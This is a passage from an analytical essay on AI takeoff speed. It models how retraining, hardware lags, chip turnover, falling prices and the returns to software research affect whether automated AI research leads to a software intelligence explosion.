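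In a companion note, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calculates how much retraining slows the acceleration. He starts from an estimate that, once AI does all AI research, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. This number is very uncertain and could be as low as 2 or higher than 10.

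Davidson then treats the development of each generation as two steps, research followed by training. For AI to improve twice as fast, both steps must take half as long. Five doublings of software efficiency halve the research time. The developer uses a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half the compute, and so in half the time. The pace of progress therefore doubles after six doublings instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20% longer.

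For example, if research takes nine months and training takes three, a new generation arrives every 12 months. After five doublings, research takes 4.5 months and training still takes three, so a generation takes 7.5 months. If a sixth doubling is used entirely to speed up training, training takes 1.5 months and the total falls to six.

More generally, if the pace would double after *N* doublings without retraining, it doubles after *N* + 1 with retraining. The additional doubling lengthens the wait by 10% if *N* is 10 but by 100% if *N* is 1, so retraining makes the most difference in scenarios where acceleration would otherwise be fastest.

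Davidson also ran a simple simulation, which produced much longer delays. It starts when a developer has just trained an AI that can do all AI research. The developer puts half of its training compute into finding better algorithms and half into continually training the AI. In the version without retraining, all the training compute goes into finding algorithms, and each discovery takes effect at once. The table shows how many months pass before progress in the simulation becomes infinitely fast. Real progress would hit some limit first.

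| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run of 100 days | Retraining, first run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the process take more than three times as long if the first run lasts 100 days, and two to two and a half times as long if it lasts 30. Davidson explains that the simulation starts with software improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025, but in the 100-day case training still takes as long as it did then. The 20% calculation assumes that developers have been shortening their training runs as research sped up, so it suits a gradual automation of AI research, while the simulation suits a sudden one.

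Automation has been gradual so far, and in October 2026 Epoch AI still answered "not yet" when considering whether AI could automate AI research. This favours the smaller delay. But the largest training runs have become longer since 2020, so developers would have to reverse that trend before Davidson's 20% figure could apply. A delay between 20% and a factor of three seems more likely than either extreme.

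Several of Davidson's simplifications also affect the result, and he calls the note rough. Developers can do research while a model trains, so treating research and training as consecutive steps overstates the delay. The calculation assumes that a developer can spread a smaller training job efficiently over all of its chips. If it can't, shortening the runs will be harder. The simulation lets training build on earlier training, which is a more favourable assumption than starting from scratch each time. Neither the calculation nor the simulation includes improvements that need no long training run, such as better prompts, better use of tools and more efficient inference. Davidson thinks large gains of this sort could allow a very fast takeoff even if pretraining remained slow.

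### Chips that cannot use the improvement

Some software improvements work poorly or not at all on older chips, partly because of memory limits. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a developer needs at least nine H100s just to hold V3, and the model's speed then depends partly on how fast the chips exchange data. The Inference Performance Index, which Jason Li introduced in November 2026 and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises, therefore compares chips by their memory and the links between them as well as their arithmetic speed. Newer chips presumably have more memory and faster links, since capacity for running AI agents has been growing faster than computing capacity. A method that needs a lot of memory will help newer chips more than older ones.

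The number formats a chip can calculate with also limit how much it gains from a software improvement. DeepSeek did most of V3's calculations with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which take half the space of the usual 16-bit ones. The H100 and H800 have circuits for these numbers, but the older A100, which Amazon still uses, does not. The owner of an A100 can store a model in this format and convert the numbers before each calculation, which saves memory but does not speed up the arithmetic. Nvidia's Blackwell chips add circuits for 4-bit floating-point numbers, so H100s will have the same problem as developers adopt that format.

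Software efficiency is then no longer the same for every chip, and effective compute becomes

*A*₁*n*₁*q*₁ + *A*₂*n*₂*q*₂ + *A*₃*n*₃*q*₃

with a separate *A* for each generation. Suppose a new method doubles efficiency, but only on chips less than a year old. Such chips supply at least 62% of the world's AI computing capacity, so effective compute rises by about 62% at first instead of 100%. If capacity grows 2.6-fold again over the next year and all the new chips are compatible, the gain reaches about 85%. The rest of the improvement arrives only as fast as new chips do. In Solow's terms, the method is a partly embodied improvement, even though it consists entirely of software.

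New methods probably run badly on existing chips less often than they could, because researchers develop them on the chips they have. A method that runs badly on those chips is unlikely to get through its early experiments.

### Public release and internal use

Some delays come from testing and adoption rather than from chips. Before releasing a model publicly, a developer may test it for dangerous abilities and then offer it to a small group of users. Customers then need time to try it and change how they work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes AI's technical progress as outpacing many of the frameworks for evaluating, governing and adopting it.

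A developer can avoid much of this delay by using a new model internally. Its researchers can start as soon as training ends, or even with an unfinished version. They know the model's faults, they don't need a polished product, and the company doesn't have to keep an older version running for customers who depend on it. The speed of research depends more on the delay before internal use than on the delay before public release, which matters more for the effect on the rest of the economy.

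Ryan Greenblatt and Alex Mallen draw a similar contrast between software and chips. They point out that if OpenAI wanted its AI to speed up chip production massively, it would have to work with companies such as ASML, which makes the machines that print chips, and wait for chipmakers to build new factories. This would make OpenAI dependent on others and show the world what its AI could do. Improving software inside one company requires much less outside cooperation, and outsiders might not notice how fast it was going.

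A company that uses a model internally still faces some delay, because it has to train the model and run it on suitable chips. Since a dangerous model can do harm before anyone releases it, Eth and Davidson suggest that companies assess, before training and deploying a model, whether it could automate AI research. They also suggest that companies commit not to let AI speed up software progress beyond some threshold, such as five times its recent pace, unless they have strong security, monitoring and outside oversight. Such commitments would deliberately bring back some of the delay that internal use avoids.

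More efficient training doesn't shorten testing either. If the 12-month cycle in the earlier example included an extra month for testing, it would last 13 months. Six doublings of software efficiency would cut it to seven months, slightly more than half its original length. As research and training got shorter, testing would take up a growing share of each cycle.

### Evidence from falling prices

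Prices give a rough check on how quickly software gains reach users. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science at about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

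Estimates vary widely with the benchmark and the method. *The Price of Progress* cites earlier work that found yearly declines of 3.23-fold on one set of mathematics problems and 24.5-fold on another. It also cites an estimate that token prices may be falling 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

These figures reflect newer chips and changes in profit margins as well as better software. The performance per dollar of AI chips has been improving by 1.49× a year. Dividing 13 by 1.49 leaves a fall of about 8.7-fold a year for everything else. *The Price of Progress* attributes only about 3× a year to better algorithms for running open models. If that also holds for the models in Roodman and Bye's data, chips and algorithms together explain a fall of about 4.5-fold a year and leave a factor of nearly 3 unexplained.

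Part of the remaining factor is probably a fall in margins. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall at a rate of 75-fold a year just after AI first reaches a level of performance, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. Martindale (2026), in *AI companies are now racing to the bottom*, also reports that competition has pushed prices down. The slower rate of 4.7× is close to the 4.5× that chips and algorithms explain. This would be expected if the early premium had disappeared by then, but it may be a coincidence, since the numbers come from different data.

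Prices can also fall because investors cover a company's losses, as Nils Lehr pointed out in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), measures what users pay for a given level of performance, which may differ from the company's cost of providing it. Eth and Davidson are more confident about the role of software. They looked at an informal estimate that the number of tokens a dollar buys had doubled every 3.6 months since late 2021, or grown about tenfold a year, and judged that software was probably responsible for the great majority of the increase.

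Smaller models also account for some of the fall in prices. A distilled model counts as better software because it does similar work with less computation on the same chips. But Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so benchmark prices may exaggerate the gain for real work. Models below a certain size probably can't be good general agents, however well developers train them. Another commenter on Roodman and Bye's article expected the full price of open-ended work, including failed attempts and human checking, to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

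The price data therefore support software progress of at least about 3× a year in running models, twice the yearly gain in chip performance per dollar. They don't support instant rollout. OpenAI cut the price by a factor of hundreds by training other models, not by patching o3, and the period over which the price fell includes the time this training took.

Software improvements therefore take effect immediately only when they change the code around a model. Software still spreads much faster than hardware, with a delay of hours to months depending on the kind of change, and longer if the change needs newer chips or has to wait for public release. Even the slower changes compare well with a better chip. In the earlier example of a developer that replaces a quarter of its chips each year, a chip with twice the performance provided two years' worth of extra computation over five years. A software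 improvement that doubled efficiency on all of the developer's chips after a three-month training run would provide four and three quarter years' worth over the same period.

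## Why the delay matters more as research speeds up

A one-year wait for a better chip makes little difference if software takes a year to double in efficiency, but if software doubles every month, it doubles 12 times before the chip arrives. The hardware lag therefore matters more as research speeds up, even if its length stays the same. This is the main reason to expect software to lead during takeoff, but it depends on several premises, and the Full Takeoff Model only partly supports it.

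### The argument step by step

The argument has five premises.

1. As AI takes over research, both software and chip designs improve faster.
2. A better chip design adds computing power only after manufacturers have made the chips and operators have installed them, and AI cannot shorten this lag nearly as much as it shortens research.
3. A software improvement reaches existing chips after a shorter delay.
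4. Software research can keep producing improvements throughout the hardware lag, using chips that already exist.
5. The fastest part of takeoff lasts no longer than the hardware lag.

If all five are true, software supplies nearly all of the extra growth in effective compute during the fastest part of takeoff.

"Extra" means growth beyond what would have happened without the acceleration. Chips designed earlier keep arriving, so computing power keeps growing at about its old rate. If it has been doubling every year, it will also double during a one-year burst of software progress. Even if AI improves chip designs as quickly as it improves software, the better chips will arrive too late to affect that year.

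The premise about continued software research is probably the least certain. Good ideas may become harder to find, or researchers may run short of compute for experiments. Forethought argues that feedback from better AI to AI research could overcome diminishing returns, but the effect of the delay can be calculated without first settling that question.

### Software doublings within one hardware lag

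If software efficiency doubles every *T* years and the hardware lag is *L* years, software improves by a factor of 2^(*L*/*T*) before a new chip design has much effect.

| Software doubling time | Lag of 6 months | Lag of 1 year | Lag of 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4× | 2× | 4× |
| 3 months | 4× | 16× | 256× |
| 1 month | 64× | 4,096× | about 17 million× |

The effect is modest at current rates. A gain of 3× a year means a doubling about every 7.6 months, so software improves threefold during a one-year lag and ninefold during a two-year lag.

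Davidson thinks software could double monthly after research is fully automated, a pace far outside experience. He wrote in 2023 that human effort alone was doubling software roughly once a year. AI that could do every cognitive task would increase the cognitive labour in software research more than tenfold, so he expected the next doubling to take a month or less.

To reach 4,096×, software would need 12 such doublings in a row, and each could be harder than the last. *Takeoff speeds report* includes an example in which each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The first four take 2, 4, 8 and 16 weeks, so software improves 16-fold in 30 weeks. The fifth would take another 32 weeks and finish after the first year ends. Even though progress keeps slowing, software improves at least 16-fold before a chip with a one-year lag has any effect. The argument therefore only requires software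 to improve quickly for about a year, even if progress doesn't keep accelerating.

Software has its own delay. If researchers have to spend three months training a model before they can use a new method, the software in use after a year contains only the first nine months of discoveries. It is 8 times as efficient instead of 16 with quarterly doublings, and 512 times instead of 4,096 with monthly doublings. Shorter training runs would recover some of this loss, but even a fixed delay of three months leaves software far ahead.

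### What a constant delay does to growth

A constant delay doesn't lower the long-run growth rate of hardware. Suppose the performance of the best chip design grows at a continuous rate *a*, so that it is *e*^(*at*) at time *t*. If the chips that manufacturers ship were designed *L* years earlier, their performance is

*e*^(*a*(*t* − *L*)) = *e*^(−*aL*) × *e*^(*at*)

The shipped chips perform worse than the newest design by a fixed factor, but they improve at the same rate *a*. With recent growth of 1.49× a year and a one-year delay, they have about two thirds of the newest design's performance.

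The delay matters when the rate of design progress changes. If progress speeds up in January and the delay is one year, buyers see no difference until the following January. With that delay, a burst of research shorter than a year produces all its hardware gains after it has ended.

The result that long-run growth stays the same assumes that progress in chip design doesn't depend on the chips already in use. During takeoff it probably would, because more computing power would run more AI researchers, who would design better chips. A delay inside such a feedback loop does lower the growth rate. In a simple version of the loop, the amount of progress at each moment is proportional to computing power *L* years earlier:

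d*x*/d*t* = *a* × *x*(*t* − *L*)

Here *x* is computing power. Its growth rate settles at the value *λ* that satisfies *λ* = *ae*^(−*λL*). Without a delay, *λ* would equal *a*. The table shows how much a delay lengthens the doubling time of a slow loop and a fast one.

| | No delay | 3-month delay | 1-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow loop (*a* = 0.7 a year) | 12 months | 14 months | 19 months |
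| Fast loop (*a* = 7 a year) | 1.2 months | 2.6 months | 5.5 months |

A one-year delay makes the slow loop take about one and a half times as long to double, but the fast loop more than four times as long. The same equation can describe a software loop with a delay of a few months. That loop also slows down, but much less than the chip loop.

The unnamed reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* similarly argues that software growth can head towards infinity in a finite time only if the delay between an advance and its use shrinks towards zero. If some minimum delay remains, AI can gain only a finite amount from each round of improvements before the next round starts. The reviewer found it plausible that delays would shrink this way but wanted Davidson to argue for it explicitly. A minimum delay would rule out the most extreme software scenarios, but software could still improve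 much faster than chips.

### How much of takeoff falls within the lag

Davidson's forecasts make it fairly unlikely that takeoff would be shorter than the hardware lag. His 20th percentile for the length of takeoff was 0.8 years and his median was 3 years, so the chance of a takeoff shorter than a one-year lag was a little over 20%. For a two-year lag, it was between 20% and 50%.

But progress would be concentrated near the end. The notes in Open Philanthropy's edition of the report describe a toy model in which takeoff starts when 80% of the distance to full automation remains. AI progresses at a speed of 1/*x*, where *x* is the distance remaining, so the time left is *x*²/2. AI therefore covers about 58% of that distance (the square root of one third) in the last third of the time, and 82% in the last two thirds.

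In a three-year takeoff with a one-year lag, hardware research done during the final 58% of the distance has no effect before takeoff ends. With a two-year lag, this applies to the final 82%. Earlier hardware research takes effect in time, so the argument is weak for the first part of a three-year takeoff and much stronger for the last year.

It may be stronger still for the period between human-level AI and AI far beyond it, which Davidson expected to last less than a year. But he also expected earlier systems to have been doing a significant share of hardware research for years before AI reached human level, so computing power might already be growing very quickly at that point. He acknowledged that the lags could instead be long enough for AI to reach human level before earlier systems had much effect on hardware. The outcome depends on how long the partly automated period lasts.

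A sudden advance in software would leave chip manufacturers the least time to respond, because it could change what AI can do on chips that already exist. Davidson put about a 6% chance on a substantial jump in AI progress around human level, meaning more than ten years of progress at the previous rate in one step. The reviewer, who followed machine learning research closely, gave more weight to this kind of surprise and mentioned chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons in steps before answering.

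### How quickly the installed base can turn over

The biggest qualification to the argument concerns the installed base of chips. Whether a large stock of old chips holds back the gains from new ones depends on how fast new production grows.

Suppose performance per chip grows at a continuous rate *a*, the number of chips made each year grows at a rate *b*, and operators never retire a chip. The computing power that manufacturers add each year, *F*, then grows at *a* + *b*. If total computing power is *K*, its growth rate is *h* = *F*/*K*. Since *F* grows at *a* + *b* and *K* grows at *h*, the ratio between them changes at the difference:

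*h*′/*h* = (*a* + *b*) − *h*

or, multiplying by *h*,

*h*′ = *h*(*a* + *b* − *h*)

Here *h*′ is the rate at which *h* changes. If new production grows faster than the total, *h* rises until it reaches *a* + *b*.

To see how quickly this happens, suppose everything has been growing at 0.7 a year, or about one doubling a year, and *a* + *b* then jumps to 7 a year, or about one doubling every five weeks. The table starts when the better chips enter volume production.

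| Months after the jump | Growth rate of total compute per year | Doubling time at that rate | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 12 months | 1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 4.5 months | 1.2 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 2.2 months | 1.9 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 1.5 months | 4.2 |
| 12 | 6.9 | 1.2 months | 111 |

The growth rate gets halfway to 7 in about four months. New production grows so quickly that the old chips soon hardly matter. If the whole base had improved at once, total compute would have risen about 1,100-fold in the first year instead of 111-fold. At this growth rate, that tenfold difference amounts to a delay of only four months.

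The starting rate makes little difference. If total compute had been growing at only 0.22 a year, Davidson's central guess for growth in chip production, *h* would still get halfway to 7 in about six months. An old installed base is a serious obstacle when production grows slowly, as in the example of a developer that replaces a quarter of its chips each year, but much less of one when production grows explosively.

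At the recent pace, the hardware lag lasts two years. The first is the wait before volume production, and the second is the time new chips take to spread through the installed base. In a very fast takeoff, the second year could shrink to a few months, but the first would stay much the same unless AI also sped up manufacturing. If the growth rates of software, chip design and chip output all jumped to 7 a year on the same day, software could improve 1,100-fold in the following year while total compute only doubled. Hardware's growth rate would then start to catch up, though hardware would still be a year or more behind.

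A rate of 7 a year is an extreme assumption for hardware. The number of chips could hardly grow that fast, so almost all of the increase would have to come from designs improving about a thousandfold in a year. The equation also assumes that factories switch to each new design as soon as it is ready, but each design needs its own photomasks and testing, and manufacturers may not want to replace a design after five weeks. The result shows only that the installed base could turn over quickly.

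### What the Full Takeoff Model shows about hardware

Davidson tested which inputs to the Full Takeoff Model matter most for takeoff speed. He moved each one from a "conservative" value, which usually means slower takeoff, to an "aggressive" one while keeping the others fixed. The compute needed to train human-level AI mattered most. The gap between that amount and the compute needed to automate 20% of tasks came second, the penalty for having many researchers work at the same time came third, and the returns to software research came fourth.

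The next three were how much easier it is to automate AI research than the rest of the economy, how much the remaining human tasks slow research down, and how far longer thinking can replace a larger training run. The seven do not include the returns to hardware research or the delay between designing a chip and selling it, although Davidson considered delays from zero to 2.5 years.

Hardware returns rank low even though Davidson's fitted returns are much higher for hardware than for software. Each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research has produced about five doublings of computation per dollar, while each doubling of spending on software research has produced about 1.25 doublings of efficiency.

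One likely explanation is that cumulative spending on hardware research grows slowly. In the model, a technology's growth rate equals the returns multiplied by the growth rate of cumulative spending.

| | Returns | Growth of cumulative spending per year | Resulting progress per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, recent spending | 5 | 5% | 25% |
| Hardware, after a long investment boom | 5 | 17% | 85% |
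| Software, during an investment boom | 1.25 | 25% | 31% |

Davidson expected both booms to begin once investors and governments recognised how valuable AI could become. Annual spending on hardware research would then grow at a continuous rate of 17% a year, but cumulative spending would take much longer to reach that growth rate because it includes decades of earlier spending.

Cumulative spending follows the same equation as the installed base. If growth in annual spending jumps from 5% to 17%, growth in cumulative spending takes about seven years to pass 10%. Davidson's figure is about eight years. Both are far longer than a three-year takeoff, so increases in human spending would barely begin to benefit from the high returns to hardware research before takeoff ended.

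AI could change the amount of research much more suddenly. If it multiplied the annual input to both fields by ten overnight, cumulative input would start growing at 50% a year for hardware and 250% a year for software. Multiplying these by the returns gives initial progress of 250% a year for hardware designs and about 310% for software. These rates are similar because the higher returns to hardware would nearly make up for its larger stock of past research.

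But hardware research would probably not receive the full tenfold increase. According to *Takeoff speeds report*, laboratory equipment and other physical capital account for 30% of the tasks in hardware research, and AI can't take those over. In the report's simplest model, ten times as much cognitive labour multiplies total research input by 10^0.7, or about five. Hardware progress would initially run at 125% a year, less than half the rate of software. The model doesn't include physical capital in software research, although limited compute for experiments plays a similar role there. The limit from physical capital reduces the influence of hardware returns on takeoff, but it is separate from the hardware lag.

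The ranking could also partly reflect the ranges that Davidson tested. An input can rank highly because takeoff is very sensitive to it, or because he was very unsure of its value and therefore tested a wide range. Davidson describes the historical evidence on software progress as massively uncertain. If he was more confident about hardware returns and tested a narrower range for them, they would have changed takeoff less, even if the model was equally sensitive to both.

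The ranking is also not very precise. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* calls this part of the work a "superficial sensitivity analysis". The reviewer points out that changing one input while keeping the others at their defaults can mislead, and suggests averaging over many values of the others and testing pairs of inputs together. This seems especially important for hardware, because the returns to hardware research, however high, can matter only if the takeoff is long relative to the delay.

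The model may also understate the importance of hardware. *Takeoff speeds report* assumes that AI will concentrate on improving software and chip designs, but not on building factories or getting more chips out of existing ones. In the model, AI raises spending on chips only by making the whole economy grow faster. Davidson calls this conservative, since demand for chips would be enormous and much AI effort would probably go into producing them.

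The ranking is consistent with the argument but provides little evidence for it. If software causes most of the acceleration, neither the returns to hardware research nor the delay in selling new chips should affect takeoff speed much. But the delay would also rank low if it made little difference. A better test would be to run the model with delays of zero, one and 2.5 years and compare how much of the growth in effective compute comes from software in each.

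### How close hardware comes to software in the simulations

Another result from the simulations is harder to reconcile with the idea that software improves faster than hardware. Davidson reports median doubling times from the 10,000 runs for computation per dollar and software efficiency, at various times before AI can automate all cognitive tasks.

| Years before full automation | Doubling time of computation per dollar | Doubling time of software efficiency |
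|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 years | 2.9 years |
| 5 | 2.7 years | 2.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 1 | 0.3 years | 0.2 years |

Two years before full automation, hardware and software improve equally fast. One year before it, computation per dollar doubles in less than four months. Hardware keeps up because AI begins to help with chip research well before it can do all of that research, and the assumed one-year delay is short enough for some of those gains to arrive.

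The difference in the last row is larger than it looks. Sustained for a year, hardware's doubling time of 0.3 years would give a tenfold improvement, and software's 0.2 years would give a 32-fold one. Because the published figures are rounded, the true medians could imply about 7× to 16× for hardware and 16× to 100× for software. Open Philanthropy's edition notes that Davidson's team calculated each median separately, so the two figures in a row generally come from different runs and don't show how far software was ahead in any one simulated takeoff.

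The hardware column also leaves out part of the hardware lag, because it covers the chips on sale, not the installed base. The stock equation suggests that, at these speeds, total compute would trail the chips on sale by about half a year. That is normally a short delay, but software would double at least twice in that time.

Davidson's starting assumptions almost guarantee the near-tie, which is the most important reason to discount it. He uses a deliberately low estimate of past software progress, so hardware and software start out improving at nearly the same speed. In recent estimates, software improves 3× a year (a continuous rate of 1.1) and chip performance per dollar improves 1.49× a year (a rate of 0.4), so software is improving almost three times as fast as chips before any takeoff begins. If AI sped up both by a similar factor, software would stay well ahead.

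A slide deck about the same framework, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, starts from assumptions closer to these. Its figures are converted here from orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year into yearly growth factors for the largest training run.

| Source of growth | Previous decade | During takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| More spending | 3.2× | 2.0× |
| Cheaper computation | 1.3× | 1.6× |
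| Better algorithms | 2.5× | 6.3× |
| Total | 10× | 20× |

Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithms' share of the growth rises from 40% in the previous decade to about 62% during takeoff, while the share from cheaper computation rises from 10% to about 15%. The deck describes its conclusions as very tentative, but they show what happens when software starts well ahead and spending growth slows.

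In these figures, software leads because it was already improving faster and because developers can't keep increasing their spending at the old rate. The hardware lag doesn't explain the lead, since both technologies improve twice as fast during takeoff, but a longer lag would add to it. The case for software during a moderate takeoff is stronger than the delay alone would suggest, although part of it has little to do with embodied improvement. The deck lists the time needed to build chip factories as a possible bottleneck after full automation, when the delay should matter more.

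### Whether research has started to speed up

The delay becomes more important only as AI speeds up research. *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that once AI performs about 25% of the cognitive tasks in software and chip design, AI automation would contribute more to progress in those fields than growing human investment does. For spending on chips, the threshold is about 45%, partly because physical capital matters more in the wider economy than in research. Bottlenecks would raise both thresholds somewhat.

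Estimates of software progress are too imprecise to show whether AI has already doubled the pace of research. A doubling would turn a gain of 3× a year into one of 9×, and both figures fall within Ho's 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

Individual examples, such as AlphaEvolve's small cut in Gemini's training time, show that AI already helps with AI research, but they don't measure its overall effect. Epoch AI's answer of "not yet" on whether AI research has been automated doesn't measure that effect either, because AI can speed up researchers' work long before it replaces them.

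Even partial automation of software research would make the hardware delay matter more. If a new chip takes a year to reach volume production and software improves 3× a year, software improves threefold during the wait. Doubling the pace of software progress would raise that gain to ninefold, and doubling it again would raise it to 81-fold.

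## Returns to software research and self-sustaining acceleration

The calculations so far have taken the pace of software research as given. Once AI does the research, that pace depends on the software. A more efficient model lets a developer run more AI researchers on the chips it already has, and a more capable model makes each researcher better. Either change takes effect within months, and the additional or better researchers then start looking for the next improvement.

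Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how large this workforce could be. OpenAI's chips can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one human working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than current models and that OpenAI would use all of this capacity for research, which is unlikely while it has customers to serve. But frontier companies employ only thousands of human researchers, so even a small share would be a huge increase. Doubling the software's efficiency would also double the AI workforce on the same chips.

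If this feedback is strong enough, it leads to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI improves its own software, while the quantity and quality of chips stay fixed. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it might not, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the machines' ability to find them.

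### The condition for acceleration

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a developer whose chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the workforce keeps growing.

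Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. The two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers keeps growing by half each time, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the research required for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two, because the workforce doubles each time.

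The returns to software research, *r*, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. If *A* is software efficiency and *Q* is all the research done so far, both set to 1 at the start, then

*A* = *Q*^*r*

To double *A*, researchers must increase *Q* by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. If research effort is proportional to software efficiency, twice as much effort goes into it. Each doubling therefore takes

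2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. The table shows what this implies if the first doubling takes one month.

| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for 5 doublings (32×) | Time for 10 doublings (1,024×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 7.3 months | 25 months |
| 1 | 1 | 5 months | 10 months |
| 1.25 | 0.87 | 3.9 months | 5.8 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 2.8 months | 3.3 months |

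When *r* is above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. That time is 7.7 months if *r* is 1.25 and 3.4 months if it is 2, but real software would reach some limit first.

The formula assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but in practice researchers duplicate some of each other's work, and some problems have to be solved in order. Davidson and Thomas Houlden allow for this in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which simulates the feedback loop. They multiply the exponent by *p*, the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the amount of parallel research labour doubles. Their median guess is 0.3, partly because researchers also need compute for experiments. Progress still accelerates only if *r* is above 1, but much more gently. With *r* at 2, each doubling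 takes 90% as long as the last, instead of 71%.

This makes a large difference to forecasts, so knowing *r* isn't enough to predict how sudden an explosion would be. Chan and colleagues calculate that software progress would become ten times as fast in about 17 months, starting from full automation and a doubling time of 4.5 months. They use an *r* of about 1.4, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. But their inputs imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas duplicated work would make it less than twice as fast. With the same *r* and a *p* of 0.3, each doubling would take 94% as long as the last, and the tenfold acceleration would take about six years.

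Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, asked a similar question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) about what he called returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more thinking ability a system gains by using the ability it has to improve itself. He drew on chess programs, economic growth and human evolution. On his reading, natural selection kept producing more capable brains without steeply diminishing returns. This may show that better minds were possible, but it doesn't give a value of *r* for AI research. Davidson and Houlden quote his conclusion that an explosion would last "months or years, or days or seconds", but they rely on recent data from machine learning and forecast something slower.

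### A burst of progress without an explosion

Progress can be very fast for a while even if *r* is below 1, because full automation suddenly increases the amount of research. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that software efficiency was doubling about every six months and guessed that automation might cut this to a month or two. Suppose the first doubling after automation takes one month and *r* is 0.8. Each doubling then takes 19% longer than the last, but progress still takes about 26 months to slow to its old pace. By then software has improved about 1,300-fold, compared with about 21-fold if the old pace had continued throughout.

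Eth and Davidson also consider a case where *r* is 0.7, so each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. By their very rough comparison, this is similar to the recent yearly improvement in frontier AI from all sources, including more and better chips. What they call a "fizzle" could therefore feel like continued rapid progress, at a time when AI could already do all AI research.

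### How researchers estimate *r*

Nobody can observe fully automated research yet, so researchers estimate *r* from research done mostly by humans and assume that AI research will have the same returns. If software efficiency and research input have both been growing at steady rates, cumulative research grows as fast as yearly research, and

*r* = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research input

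with both expressed as continuous rates. The calculation is easy, but both inputs are hard to measure.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, its staff grew at 0.85 a year, or 2.3×, while training efficiency grew at 1.1 a year, or 3×. Dividing efficiency growth by staff growth gives an *r* of 1.3. But research also uses compute, and OpenAI's was growing at 1.3 a year. If compute gets two thirds of the weight, as in their central estimate, research input grew at about 1.15 a year and *r* is slightly below 1. Cunningham and colleagues also weight each input by its share of research spending. They assume that software efficiency and research input both tripled each year, which gives an *r* of about 1. They had to guess the spending shares because the companies don't publish them.

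It is also unclear whose research to count. The transformer's residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, came from computer vision, and OpenAI's staff also build on academic papers. Counting only OpenAI's staff and compute leaves out this outside work, but counting every AI paper would include many that never helped language models. Ho and Whitfill think a broader count would probably raise *r*, because academic research has grown more slowly than the companies have, so the same software progress would have come from slower growth in input.

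Research input may now be growing much faster than these estimates assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues infer that OpenAI's research input is growing much faster than before, but they can't say how much faster without knowing the size of that share.

The rate of software progress is at least as uncertain. If research input grows at 0.86 a year, the figure Tadepalli uses, then software progress of 2.23× a year implies an *r* of 0.93, 3× implies 1.28 and 10× implies 2.7. All three rates are published estimates, so the choice among them can determine whether the model predicts an explosion.

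### Published estimates

Davidson's 2023 estimates of returns to research for the Full Takeoff Model were 1.25 for software and about 5 for AI chips. According to Eth and Davidson, his estimate for computing hardware over a longer period was about 7. In 2025, they collected estimates for several kinds of software, most from Epoch AI. The table adds later estimates.

| Field | Source | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
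|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Eth and Davidson | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Computer chess | Eth and Davidson | 0.8 | |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | Eth and Davidson | 1.6 | |
| Programs for solving logic problems | Eth and Davidson | 3.5 | |
| Linear programming | Eth and Davidson | 1.1 | |
| Algorithms in general | Eth and Davidson | About 4 | |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
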